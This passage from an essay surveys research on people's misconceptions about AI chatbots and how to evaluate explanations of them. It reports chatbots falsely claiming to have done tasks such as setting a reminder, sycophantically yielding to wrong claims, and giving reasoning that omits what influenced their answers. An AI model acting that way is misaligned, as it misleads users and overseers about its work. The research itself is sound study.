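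Kieras and Bovair's principle offers a simpler explanation for why the video didn't help. The mistakes came from an extra step, in which the language model rewrote two of the suggestions to include an error. The video's listed topics don't include that step, so participants couldn't have inferred from the structural model that the suggestions would contain spelling mistakes. They also didn't need a model to find the mistakes, since people in both groups noticed mistakes just by reading. A warning that two in five suggestions contained an error would probably have helped more than either video, but it would have spoiled the experiment.

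### Choosing the target model from the user's decisions

These studies suggest that a designer choosing a target model should list the decisions the user has to make, work out what the user must predict to make each one well, and include only the parts of the system that support those predictions.

Someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails has to decide how much background to give, so they need to know about the page. They can judge the result by reading it, and may never need to know where the words come from. A law clerk who asks the same chatbot for precedents has to decide which citations to check, so the clerk needs to know that the generator can invent a case, and whether a search tool found each case it cites. The database misconception is therefore dangerous for the clerk, though almost harmless for someone drafting emails.

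The company still needs to address the email writer's misconception. A phaser panel has one purpose, but someone who drafts emails with a chatbot on Monday may ask it about a drug dose on Tuesday. For a general-purpose product, the list should include the riskiest decisions that users commonly make, even if most users rarely face them. A company that sells a tool only for drafting emails could reasonably use a smaller target model.

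The designer also has to check what else users might infer from each part of the explanation. A true statement about a filter may lead users to assume a quality check that doesn't exist, so the designer should also state what the filter doesn't catch. The designer could probably find such problems by trying the explanation on a few people and asking what they now expect the system to do.

The evaluator can base the test on the same list of decisions. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes combining prediction tasks with interviews as promising. The evaluator could show the clerk two answers, one with a search result attached and one without, and ask which citations need checking and why. If the clerk wants to check only the answer that looks badly written, the explanation has failed, even if the clerk can describe the generator well.

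## What people wrongly believe about AI systems

A designer who has chosen a target model also needs to know which of users' beliefs conflict with it. Researchers have looked for such beliefs among schoolchildren, chatbot users and writers on AI, but their evidence ranges from a national survey to interviews with five students.

### A hidden mind in the computer

People attributed minds to computers long before chatbots. In *Language-independent conceptual "bugs" in novice programming*, Pea (1986) argued that beginners from primary school to college made the same three kinds of mistake in any programming language. In parallelism bugs, the novice thinks the computer can attend to several lines of a program at once. For example, a line near the top may print "You win" if the score is 10. If a later line raises the score to 10, the novice expects the message to appear, although the computer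 has already passed the instruction to print it. In intentionality bugs, the novice credits the program with goals or foresight. In egocentrism bugs, the novice leaves out a step because the program's purpose seems obvious.

Pea traced all three to a "superbug", the assumption that a hidden mind in the programming language can work out what the programmer means. In an ordinary programming language, this assumption soon leads to an error message. A chatbot often does work out what someone means from a badly worded request, so users who make the same assumption can predict its behavior fairly well. They then have less reason to question their other beliefs about the hidden mind, such as that it checks its facts.

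### Six ideas among school students

Marx, Witt and Leonhardt (2024), in *Identifying Secondary School Students' Misconceptions about Machine Learning*, interviewed five students about face recognition and ChatGPT and identified six misconceptions. Marx had earlier led an interview study of eight German school students. Marx and colleagues later combined the 2024 results with other research into a slightly different list of six misconceptions, which they traced to two main sources.

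Some misconceptions come from knowledge of ordinary programs. Students who believe in programmed behaviour think developers wrote all or part of what the system does, and some think it needs no training. Students who believe in exactness expect precise, infallible results and overlook the role of probability. Both beliefs are roughly right for a pocket calculator. Students who believe in storage think the system keeps its training examples and consults them later, so that an image recogniser compares each new photo with its stored ones. Students also tend to see computers in general as all-knowing stores of data.

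The other source is the idea that AI resembles a human mind. Students who believe in continuous learning think a system keeps learning after its release, partly from its users. Those who believe in autonomous data acquisition think it looks for and selects the data it needs, but developers collect the data or define what the system should gather. Students tend to apply this second belief to chatbots, voice assistants and search engines, and usually also think the system understands what it finds.

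The sixth idea, quality through quantity, is that enough data will make a system work well, even if the data are poor. This belief could come from either source, since people improve with practice and a database can answer more questions as it grows.

The source of a misconception affects how to correct it. Someone who believes that a chatbot's behaviour is programmed knows something true about ordinary software and needs to learn where it stops applying. The explanation could be that programmers write the rules a spreadsheet uses to add up a column, but for a chatbot they write a training procedure that sets the weights. Warning this person that AI isn't human would not help and might make things worse, because a user who hears that a chatbot is "only a machine" could conclude that it follows its programmers' rules exactly.

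People can also hold the same belief for different reasons. One person may expect a chatbot to keep learning because humans do, and another because their phone's keyboard has picked up their slang. An evaluator could identify the reason by asking, "What else works like this?"

### Whether the misconceptions are deep

Bewersdorff, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Myths, Mis- and Preconceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, screened 591 studies and kept the 25 that presented original empirical research, in English, on learners' ideas about AI in formal education. These studies came from six continents, though mostly from Europe and North America, and focused mainly on schools and universities.

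A 2023 review found that learners often knew little about AI and attributed human characteristics to AI systems. Some had a narrow view of what AI includes and can do, and many had vague or all-or-nothing views of its dangers and benefits. The review is good evidence that students commonly think of AI as human-like. But ChatGPT only appeared in November 2022, so the review can contain little about people who use a chatbot every day.

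In *Finnish 5th and 6th graders' misconceptions about artificial intelligence*, Mertala and Fagerlund identify three kinds of misconception in survey answers from 195 children. Some children thought AI was something that happens in people's own minds, some pictured a human-like being, and others pictured a machine with intelligence or knowledge already installed. The researchers suggest that features of a language can contribute to such ideas. The Finnish word for AI, *tekoäly*, may be an example, because it joins *äly* ("intelligence") to *teko*, which means "artificial" at the start of a compound but "deed" on its own.

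Most of the children rated their knowledge of AI as low, and Mertala and Fagerlund concluded that the misconceptions were more superficial than profound. That seems right for a child who guessed the meaning of an unfamiliar word, since the child may have formed the idea only while answering the survey. Strike and Posner warned that this could happen.

But a low self-rating is weak evidence of how easily a particular belief will change. A child can admit to knowing nothing about AI and still be certain that computers contain facts that somebody put there. Even a hesitant answer could reflect one of Chi's category mistakes. Correcting the children and asking them again some weeks later would be more informative.

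### What adults say about chatbots

Adults have some of the same ideas. In the US survey, Mishra found that 86% of adults knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text, but only 28% correctly said that a chatbot guesses the next words from patterns it has learned. 45% said that it looks up answers in a database, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a human in the background writes each answer.

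On a separate question about how AI systems learn to write, 39% of people correctly answered that the systems read huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written rules for writing and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. Frequent users did better on this question, but not on the one about how a chatbot responds, which only 27% of them answered correctly.

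The shares for the four answers about how a chatbot responds add up to 100%, which suggests that people who didn't know had to guess. Only 6% chose the human writer, so if guessers had spread evenly over the four answers, they would make up at most 24% of the sample and account for at most 6 of the 45 percentage points for the database. But guessers probably prefer answers that sound sensible, so a larger part of that 45% may have had a gap in their knowledge rather than a firm belief. Others may have been thinking of chatbots that search the web.

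Mishra also reports that only 51% of people understood that AI can make things up. The question was about the word "hallucination", which 21% thought meant that the AI creates images in its mind and 18% thought meant that too many questions had overwhelmed it. It therefore tested vocabulary as well as understanding, since someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a recipe may never have heard the term.

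Evidence that adults think of AI systems as human-like is weaker. Imagining the Digital Future (2025), a research centre at Elon University, surveyed 500 US users of language models, and 11% said that the model they used seems to express sadness. But people can say this of a model, as they can of a cartoon character, without believing that it feels anything.

Interviews show more of users' reasoning. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, asked 18 Chinese users, aged 19 to 27, how chatbot memory works, using ChatGPT's memory feature as the main example. That feature extracts notes from conversations and feeds relevant ones back to the model later. Some users thought memory lasts only a single conversation. Others thought their chats become part of the model's training data, and one worried that this happened "from the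 very beginning". A third group came closer to the truth, describing a system that summarises conversations and keeps selected points separately. Many admitted they didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

The first two beliefs are misconceptions for only some products, so an evaluator has to write the correct answers for a specific product and its current settings.

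Limited evidence also suggests that people may still believe language models retrieve their answers even after instruction. In *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), 61 non-experts each spent a guided session with one of two tools that show how language models work. Among the 32 who used the newer tool, the difference between producing an answer and retrieving it was one of the lowest-scoring learning goals. However, only one question covered this goal, and nobody took a pre-test.

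### What users ask assistants to do

People's requests can also reveal what they expect of a system. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, October 2025, later extended) looked for false expectations in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with a free chatbot from April 2023 to May 2024. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but couldn't browse the web, run code, accept files or remember earlier conversations. The researchers therefore knew when a prompt assumed an ability the chatbot didn't have.

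The researchers used language models to screen 11,429 English conversations containing Python code, then checked the likely cases by hand. After they removed duplicates and conversations in other languages, 754 remained, of which 450 contained at least one of eight possible misconceptions. In 221, the user expected the assistant to read a web page or another online source. Users treated it as a calculator in 85, expected it to run code in 84, and asked for pictures or other non-text output in 62.

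The other four were rare. In eight conversations the user assumed that the assistant remembered an earlier conversation, in seven that it could use the user's own computer, and in six that it knew about software newer than its training data. In five, the user tried to reset the conversation with a command such as "clear".

O'Brien and colleagues found five kinds of response to these requests. The assistant sometimes refused, and sometimes answered with a warning about its limits. Sometimes it substituted another task, such as writing a program to draw a graph when the user wanted the graph itself. It also attempted some tasks without mentioning any limits. Asked to calculate the earth's temperature, it gave a figure close to absolute zero, and the user went on to the next problem. In the worst cases, it falsely said it had done the task, such as setting a reminder for a phone call when it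 had no access to a calendar.

An automated search for phrases such as "I cannot" found explicit refusals in 30.7% of the 450 conversations. The share was 62.9% for requests for pictures and other non-text output, and 25.3% for requests for online sources. A text-only chatbot can't easily fake a picture, but it can invent a summary of a web page.

This may affect how long the misconceptions last. The researchers used internet addresses to identify probable repeat users. Of 144 addresses with a request that assumed web access, 26 (18%) made such requests in more than one conversation. None of the 62 that asked for non-text output did so again. In Posner and colleagues' terms, a missing picture gives the user a reason for dissatisfaction that an invented summary doesn't. But people who wanted pictures may have gone to another service without changing their beliefs.

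All of this evidence about beliefs is indirect. Someone who asks a chatbot to open a link may be testing it, and the researchers suspected that at least 79 of the 450 conversations contained pasted coursework. The calculator category is probably the weakest, because people also ask friends to do sums without thinking of them as calculators. The team dropped several other categories because they couldn't tell what the user believed. For instance, a user who asks whether a program "works" might want the chatbot to run it or just to read it through.

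The count of 450 doesn't measure how common the beliefs are, because the screening will have missed some cases and the chatbot's users probably came mostly from the IT community. Many current assistants can browse the web and run code, so a user who makes the same request today may be right to believe the assistant can carry it out.

Most of these are what Chi would call false beliefs, and a sentence such as "This assistant can't open links" could correct them. O'Brien and colleagues recommend putting such information in the interface, outside the conversation, because the assistant's own statements about its abilities are unreliable.

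### Slogans that dismiss AI

People can also underestimate AI. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) argues that dismissive slogans such as "just autocomplete" distort people's reasoning as much as human-like descriptions do. Each presents a real feature of these systems as a complete description.

Lin's alternative is a minimal model built on four distinctions. The first is between a language model's initial training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text, and the finished product, which has had further training and may have tools and filters. The second is between the range of continuations the model has learned and the one a user sees.

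The third distinction divides memory into the weights, the current input and external storage, which match the generator, page and notebook of the notional machine described earlier. The weights hold a compressed and imperfect record of the training data. The fourth distinction is between competence at a task and agency, which involves having beliefs and intentions. Lin uses the four distinctions to diagnose six misconceptions, two of which come in opposite versions.

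| Misconception | What is true in it | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language models are just autocomplete | Their training begins with predicting the next piece of text | Further training and tools let the finished system do much more |
| They give the average of the internet | They learn which continuations are likely | They learn many possible continuations, and prompts and settings affect which one appears |
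| They just memorise their training data | They can reproduce some passages | Most of their output recombines patterns from many sources |
| They remember everything about me, or nothing | Weights stay fixed during use, and some products store information elsewhere | The weights, the current input and external storage are different kinds of memory |
| Safety training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters | The training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills |
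| They think like humans, or understand nothing | They can do many tasks without a human-like mind | Competence at a task does not require human beliefs or intentions |

The first misconception leads to bad predictions, though it can sound well informed. In one of Lin's examples, a language model connected to genomics databases scored 0.83 on a test about genes, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. A user who thinks of the connected system as autocomplete would expect it to do badly. AlphaEvolve, another example, uses language models to propose solutions and automatic checks to select them. It improved on the best known solutions to several mathematical problems, which a user would not expect from a system that only repeats or averages existing text.

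Teachers can pass on these errors too. In *(Mis)conceptions about Artificial Intelligence*, Bahr (2026) warns educators about false beliefs such as "more data is always better", then calls the leading generative models "just stochastic parrots with good marketing". A stochastic parrot is a system that strings likely words together without regard to meaning. According to Lin, the phrase originally stood for a much broader criticism, which also covered where the training data came from and the harms of synthetic text. Bahr adds that a chatbot that says it is hungry is repeating whatever occurs most often in its data. This claim is close to the second misconception in the table.

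An explanation could correct a user's belief that an AI system is like a human but leave the user underrating the system. For example, a user might stop believing that a chatbot has feelings and decide instead that it only repeats its training text. That user may then ignore the chatbot's correct warning about a drug interaction. The explanation would still pass a test whose wrong answers all describe AI as human, so the test also needs wrong answers that underrate the system.

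Lin's taxonomy is a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how many people hold each misconception, but its examples show that some misconceptions appear in official documents. The publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science both tell authors that AI tools are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking", which Lin considers too sweeping.

The sixth misconception is also harder to mark as wrong than the others. Engineers can check whether a model's weights change during a chat, but Lin's claim that current models lack human-like understanding and consciousness is partly philosophical. Answers would be easier to mark if an evaluator instead asked which tasks users expect the system to do well.

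### How strong the evidence is

Research on how students learn about AI is still at an early stage, and Jetzinger and Michaeli (2026) describe the findings on students' difficulties as limited. The table lists the best-documented misconceptions first. Those lower down have less evidence but may still be common, since few researchers may have looked for them.

| Misconception | Main evidence | Strength of the evidence |
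| --- | --- | --- |
| The system stores examples or answers and looks them up | 45% of 2,301 US adults in the survey analysed by Mishra; four student studies cited by Marx and colleagues | Strong, though some adults may have guessed |
| Programmers wrote rules for what it does | 33% of the same adults; five student studies | Strong, with the same caution |
| AI is like a human mind | Many of the 25 studies reviewed by Bewersdorff and colleagues; 195 Finnish children | Good for students, weak for adults |
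| The assistant has abilities that it lacks, such as web access | 450 conversations found by O'Brien and colleagues | Good for what people request, indirect for what they believe |
| Its results are exact or objective | Several student studies, including the five interviews by Marx, Witt and Leonhardt | Moderate for students |
| It keeps learning from its users | Two student studies; some of the 18 users interviewed by Zhang and colleagues | Moderate, from small samples |
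| More data makes it better, whatever their quality | Three studies cited by Marx and colleagues; Bahr's experience | Moderate |
| It finds and selects its own training data | Two student studies | Limited |
| It is just autocomplete, or the average of the internet | Slogans and publishers' policies collected by Lin | Examples only |
| Safety training is a removable filter | Lin's argument | No count of believers, and no example in the policies that Lin examined |

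## Where beliefs about AI depart from the theories' assumptions

Researchers developed the theories of conceptual change largely from lessons about force, heat, blood and the shape of the earth. Those topics have several features that make misconceptions easier to define and study. AI lacks many of those features, so an evaluator can't apply the theories unchanged.

| What the theories assume | Why it suits school science | How AI differs |
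| --- | --- | --- |
| The correct account is agreed and stable | Physicists don't argue about whether a thrown ball contains a force | Experts dispute whether language models have beliefs, and a product update can make a true statement false |
| Everyday categories are reliable | Dogs respond to people and chairs don't | A chatbot is an artefact that responds |
| The naive idea predicts badly | The single-loop model sends blood to the wrong place | Treating a chatbot as if it had aims often predicts its answers |
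| Explaining by purpose is an error | A stone doesn't fall in order to reach the ground | Developers train a system for a purpose |
| Years of perception entrench misconceptions | People have pushed and lifted things since infancy | Many people first used a chatbot only a few years ago |
| The object is silent | Heat offers no account of itself | A chatbot will explain itself to anyone who asks |

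### Disputed answers and changing products

Chi gave three reasons for taking most of her examples from science. People can agree fairly easily on the correct account, researchers first recognised misconceptions in science, and she had data on some of the topics. The first reason matters most for AI, because an evaluator can't mark an answer wrong without an agreed correct account.

Experts agree on much of how a language model works, but they disagree about whether it has a mind. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, describes them as "deeply divided". They dispute whether AI systems could be conscious and whether a model's internal states really represent anything. He distinguishes three views of users' talk about a chatbot's beliefs and desires. On one view, such talk is false and inappropriate. On another, it is false but useful, like discussing the motives of a character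 in a novel. On the third, which he develops, it may be right to attribute something like belief and desire to language models, within limits.

Explaining the mechanism doesn't settle this dispute. Some critics argue that a language model "just" predicts text, so psychological terms aren't needed to explain what it does. Shevlin objects that descriptions at different levels can both be true. A calculator, for example, moves charge around a circuit and also adds. A user could therefore understand text prediction very well and still say, with some philosophers' support, that a chatbot believes Paris is in France. Lin would mark this user wrong, because Lin's taxonomy counts attributing human-like thought to AI as a misconception.

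Other answers become wrong when a product changes. "It searches the web" is false of a language model on its own but true of many current chatbots. Lin cites a test of factual questions on which GPT-4's accuracy improved by 32.6% to 49.0% when software retrieved relevant documents and added them to the prompt, with no change to the model itself. If a company adds web search and leaves an old help page online, new users who read the page will form a misconception.

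Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, count an explanation as successful if it leaves the user with a coherent mental model, meaning one that further observations of the system don't contradict. Accuracy helps but isn't part of the definition, which makes the standard attractive where experts disagree about the truth. But whether an explanation meets the standard depends heavily on which observations the user makes. Someone who believes the system looks up its answers in a database and asks only about famous people may never see a contradiction.

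Researchers can still avoid the dispute by limiting the target model to behaviour that engineers can check, such as whether the chatbot would give the same answer to a reworded question.

### Everyday categories and responsive machines

Chi observes that people usually put things in the right category in everyday life. If a furry object wags its tail and obeys commands, it is almost certainly a live dog. Her diagram of categories labels living beings "responsive" and artefacts "non-responsive". Robot dogs and chatbots are responsive artefacts, so people who rely on responsiveness, normally a reliable cue, can put them in the wrong category.

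Young children have trouble judging whether robots are alive. In *Preschoolers' anthropomorphizing of robots*, 93% of five-year-olds correctly said that animals are alive and 84% correctly said that ordinary artefacts are not, but their answers about two robots were no better than chance.

In 2004, Peter Kahn and his colleagues suggested the new-ontological-category hypothesis, that people might come to see such machines as a new basic kind of thing, neither alive nor not alive. *Behaving as or behaving as if?* (Severson and Carlson, 2010) reviews the early evidence. In one study, children aged 7 to 15 spent time with a robot dog. Only 21% said it was alive, but 74% said it could have feelings and 83% said it could be their friend. So at least 53% thought it could have feelings but did not call it alive.

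According to Severson and Carlson, the hypothesis needs five kinds of evidence. Children's judgments would have to cut across the existing categories and express real beliefs, not pretence. Children would have to see the robot as similar to a person or animal in what it does, though not in how it is built. The judgments would have to last as children grow up and be more common in generations raised with more advanced robots.

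The robot-dog study supports the first requirement, but pretence is hard to rule out. In experiments by Clifford Nass and colleagues, adults gave a computer tutor more polite feedback when they answered questions on the same computer than when they filled in a paper form. Yet they said it was inappropriate to attribute human traits to computers. Nass thought people applied social habits without thinking, while the psychologist Herbert Clark thought they were knowingly playing along. Chatbot users show a similar split between what they believe and how they react. *Digital Companionship* (2025) describes a 23-year-old man who doubted that his chatbot was alive but would hesitate to delete the app because it would feel like "killing it".

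The evidence on age is mixed. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 met a humanoid robot, which an experimenter later put in a closet despite its objections. Most said it had feelings, but the 15-year-olds were less inclined than the younger children to see it as a mental and social being. However, *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* reports no relation between children's ages and their views of a chatbot. The children thought the chatbot was about as able as a human to think and decide for itself, but less able to experience things.

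A difference between generations would take decades to observe. In *Exploring children's exposure to voice assistants and their ontological conceptualizations of life*, Festerling, Siraj and Malmberg (2022) instead compared children of one generation who had different amounts of contact with assistants such as Alexa. Among 143 American children aged 7 to 11, those with more contact tended to draw some sharper distinctions between kinds of thing. This is a correlation, and the researchers couldn't be certain that a child had completed each online survey. They also raise the possibility that there is no single correct way to classify technology for children to grow into.

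Adults also distinguish thinking from feeling when they judge AI systems. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 US adults rated AI systems alongside animals, people and objects. Overall, the AI systems scored between inanimate objects and ants on planning and self-control. ChatGPT scored about the same as a rock on pleasure and pain. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, participants gave language models an average of 59 for intelligence-related traits such as memory and deciding, but 12 on the same scale for traits such as happiness and hope.

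Survey results on whether people think chatbots are conscious probably conflict less than they seem to. In a US survey cited by Ladak and colleagues, 10% of people believed that ChatGPT was sentient. In a study cited by Shevlin, about two-thirds of participants gave a probability above zero that it had conscious experiences. In a survey of more than 3,000 people across 70 countries, roughly one-third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious or sentient. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance counts towards the two-thirds but probably not the 10%, and someone who once had a passing suspicion could count towards the one-third. An evaluator should therefore ask how sure people are and whether they believe it now.

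Weisman (2022), in *Extraordinary entities*, doubts that robots are so exceptional, because plants, germs and spirits have also always been hard to classify as animate or inanimate. She suggests also asking which causes people think can affect a thing. For example, adults tend to explain robots in terms of memory and goals but not illness or growth.

Her suggestion leads to better test questions than "Is a chatbot more like a person or a tool?" For example, an evaluator could ask whether a chatbot's answers would get worse after it had served millions of people without a rest. A user who says yes because the chatbot would get tired is applying human biology to it. The evaluator should also ask for the user's reason, since someone could say yes because heavy demand could slow the service or lead the company to switch users to a weaker model.

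Chi's central point, that people infer a thing's properties from the category they put it in, still applies to AI. But telling people the right category is less useful when no familiar category fits, because a label such as "only a tool" also creates wrong expectations. It is safer to teach and test a chatbot's properties separately.

### When treating a system as a mind works

The naive ideas in Chi's examples lead to wrong predictions, which can show people that the ideas are mistaken. Treating a machine as an agent with beliefs and aims, by contrast, often leads to correct predictions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. He distinguished it from predicting a system's behavior from its physical workings (the physical stance) or from what its designers made it to do (the design stance). His standard example is a chess computer. No player could trace its circuits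 during a game, but a player who assumes that it knows the rules and wants to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen.

The intentional stance works similarly well for many chatbot requests. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler and mentions that she has a newborn baby. If she treats the chatbot as an assistant that understands her aim, she will expect the letter to take her side and mention the baby. She will probably be right, and an explanation of text prediction would not have helped her foresee either of these things.

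The stance fails if she also treats the letter as the chatbot's considered opinion. She reads in the letter that the landlord must pay for a hotel until the boiler works, and books one. If the landlord had asked the same chatbot for a reply, it might have written an equally fluent argument that he owed nothing. A human adviser who believed one side would probably find it harder to argue the other with such conviction.

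People's ideas about minds can also mislead them when two devices share information. According to *Theory of AI Mind*, adults understood that two conversational AI devices, unlike two people, may share the same "beliefs", but children aged three to eight treated the devices just like separate people.

The intentional stance may not compete with a technical explanation. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) based three short videos on Dennett's stances. One explained how language models generate text, one presented the models as tools for certain tasks, and one presented them as possible companions. The researchers randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch one of the videos or none, then asked them to what extent they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions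 or feeling tired.

People who watched the companion video rated these capacities higher than the other groups did. The machine and tool videos did not change the ratings, although they affected trust and general feelings about language models. In a second experiment with 604 people, the machine video made participants less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers.

A technical explanation can therefore make people more careful without changing what they think about a system's mind. People who saw no video may have rated many mental capacities so low that the machine video could hardly lower the ratings further. Or viewers may have seen no conflict between the mechanism and those capacities. In either case, an evaluator who measured only beliefs about minds would have missed the benefit.

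People also apply the intentional stance to the explanation itself. Jacovi and colleagues draw on research into folk concepts of behaviour, the everyday ideas people use to explain what others do. One concept is the actor's internal representation, or how the actor sees the situation. Another is whatever caused the actor to see it that way. A third is external causes, which affect the outcome but not the actor's view.

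Their example is a self-driving car that misreads a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h because there is debris on its camera. Driving at 50, it hits an unseen bump, leaves the road and crashes into a wall. The mistaken speed limit is the internal representation. The sign, the camera and the debris are the causes of that representation, and the bump is an external cause of the crash.

If an explanation leaves out one of these parts, people may guess it. Suppose the manufacturer reported only that the car drove at 50 km/h in a 20 km/h zone. A reader might conclude that the car ignores speed limits and expect it to speed everywhere. The full explanation suggests a narrower problem, which cleaning the camera might fix.

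Jacovi and colleagues argue that many current explanation methods leave out at least one part. A feature attribution, for example, can highlight words without showing how the system used them. The user who thought the system used a database filled that gap by assuming the words were search terms. People with technical training also make such assumptions. In a study by Ehsan and colleagues that the paper cites, both AI students and non-experts read human-like thinking into AI explanations, especially those in ordinary language. Jacovi and colleagues analyze explanation methods but don't test whether including the missing parts prevents misreadings.

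People who take the intentional stance, predicting an AI system's behavior by attributing beliefs and goals to it, will pass a test made up of everyday cases. So will people who hold the valve theory of thermostats, which is the belief that a higher setting heats a room faster. For a tenant who uses the system, a better test question would be, "What would the system write if your landlord asked?"

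### When a purpose is a good explanation

Physics teachers have good reason to discourage students from saying that a stone falls because it wants to reach the ground. Chi similarly warns against attributing intentions to emergent processes. In industrial England, moths became darker over generations because birds ate more of the lighter ones, not because any moth was trying to hide.

For tools, purpose is often the right explanation. A kettle switches itself off because its designers wanted to stop it boiling dry. AI systems lie somewhere between the moths and the kettle. Training makes behaviour that scores well on some measure more common, much as predation made dark moths more common, but developers choose the measure and usually the data too.

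Lin uses the language model DeepSeek-R1 as a case study. In its official app, the model refuses to answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen protests or gives the Chinese government's line. The explanation "it refuses because somebody wanted it to" is correct here, because the developers trained the model under state rules and the app also has filters that can interrupt or overwrite its answers.

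But when a longer request includes a politically sensitive question, the model can also stop reasoning step by step, which looks more like a side effect than anyone's goal. The chatbot that wouldn't explain how to "kill" a frozen program is a clearer case of an unintended refusal. An explanation would therefore mislead users if it taught them either to ignore purpose, which matters for understanding the Tiananmen refusals, or to look for a purpose behind every refusal, including the one about the frozen program.

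Users can also confuse what the company wants with what training rewarded. Suppose a chatbot gives in when a user wrongly insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The company presumably doesn't want this, but training could still produce it if people rated agreeable answers highly. A user who thinks the chatbot wants to be liked might correctly expect it to give in again, but might also assume that it is hiding its real opinion and will reveal it if asked to be honest. A user who thinks the company programmed it to agree might expect an engineer to fix this by deleting a line of code.

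An evaluator could ask separately, "Did anyone want the chatbot to do this?" and "What made it more likely to?" The answer to the first question is always no for the moths, but for an AI system it depends on the behaviour. Users therefore need to learn how to tell which behaviours someone wanted, and sometimes only the developer will know.

### Recent beliefs with older roots

According to Chi, the most stubborn misconceptions in physics persist from elementary school to college and also appear in the history of science. People have had much less time to form beliefs about chatbots and may have gotten them from a film, an advertisement or a few minutes of use. Lin cites evidence that computer scientists increasingly describe AI in human terms in their papers and that news coverage amplifies this language.

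Some of these beliefs are easy to influence. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a video of less than five minutes raised people's ratings of language models' mental capacities. Ladak and colleagues describe another study in which people rated ChatGPT higher on agency and experience after seeing its responses to three short prompts. These findings, along with the Finnish researchers' view that most of the children's errors were superficial, suggest that many users need enrichment rather than conceptual change.

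But in both studies, people moved towards a more human-like view of AI, and it may be harder to move them the other way. The studies also don't show how long the new views last. Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment nine months later, but did not report following up with the original viewers.

A recent belief can also rest on a much older one. *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that people assume a mind lies behind fluent, relevant language because, for most of history, only humans produced it. Someone who first used a chatbot last week has relied on that assumption since childhood. The belief that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database similarly draws on long experience with ordinary computers.

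Correcting the recent belief may leave the older one in place. Festerling and colleagues describe an experiment in which children still placed a robot somewhere between humans and computers after researchers taught them that it lacked human psychological capacities. That is a defensible place for a talking robot, so the lesson may not have failed. But the result suggests that information about one machine may not change a general habit of attributing minds to things that talk.

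The distinction between enrichment and conceptual change is still useful, but an evaluator can't tell from the topic alone which one a user needs. The evaluator can start by telling the user in one sentence that the chatbot doesn't look up its answers in a database, then asking about a situation the sentence didn't mention. If the user answers well, a longer lesson is probably unnecessary. If the user repeats the sentence but still expects the chatbot to return nothing when asked about a person who never existed, the explanation has to address the user's older idea that computers look up stored answers.

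### Systems that describe themselves

A chatbot might tell users that their mistaken beliefs about it are right, which a falling stone can't do for students who misunderstand its motion. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious. Shevlin recounts that in the transcripts Lemoine released, LaMDA claimed to have "inner thoughts" and to feel happy or sad at times. The television producer Rob Burley later wrote about his friendship with "Tom", an instance of Anthropic's chatbot Claude that claimed to be sentient.

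Ordinary phrases such as "I think" and "I remember" give the same impression less dramatically. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists first-person self-reference, names, voices and emotional language among the human-like cues that designers deliberately introduce. Lin adds that training encourages socially reassuring answers in the first person.

A chatbot's statements about whether it is conscious are weak evidence either way. Researchers can induce a model to claim consciousness, as the title of *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) indicates, and developers can train a model to deny it.

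A system's account of how it reached an answer is easier to check. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it got 95, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as taught in school. The answer was right, but the explanation didn't match the computation. A user would have no reason to doubt the explanation, because most people would do the sum that way.

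A model's written reasoning can also omit what influenced its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by other researchers at Anthropic, tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, so these figures may not apply to current products.

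A model's descriptions of itself are sometimes related to what happens inside it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey inserted a pattern of activity representing a particular concept into Claude models and asked them whether they detected anything unusual. In the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. This is evidence of a limited ability, but a user who reads a chatbot's explanation of itself can't tell whether it is accurate.

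A chatbot's explanation of its own error can reinforce a user's mistaken belief about how it works. Conceptual-change researchers didn't face this difficulty when they studied beliefs about stones or blood. Suppose a user believes that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, and objects when it invents a biography. If the chatbot replies, "Sorry, I must have misread the record", the user can explain away the error and keep that belief. Students who met contradictory evidence in physics lessons had to come up with such excuses themselves.

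A chatbot can also correct a misconception when it matters. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) places chatbots that claim to be human-like, with agency and a self, at level 3 of its scale, and chatbots that correct the user and are open about the illusion at level 1. But a correction has to be accurate, so it is safer to put it in an interface label based on the software's record of whether a search took place.

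An evaluator therefore needs to know what the system told users about itself as well as what was in the official explanation. If participants use the chatbot between the explanation and the final test, the evaluator should save those conversations. Otherwise, a good explanation could appear to have failed because the chatbot later told someone it had checked its records.

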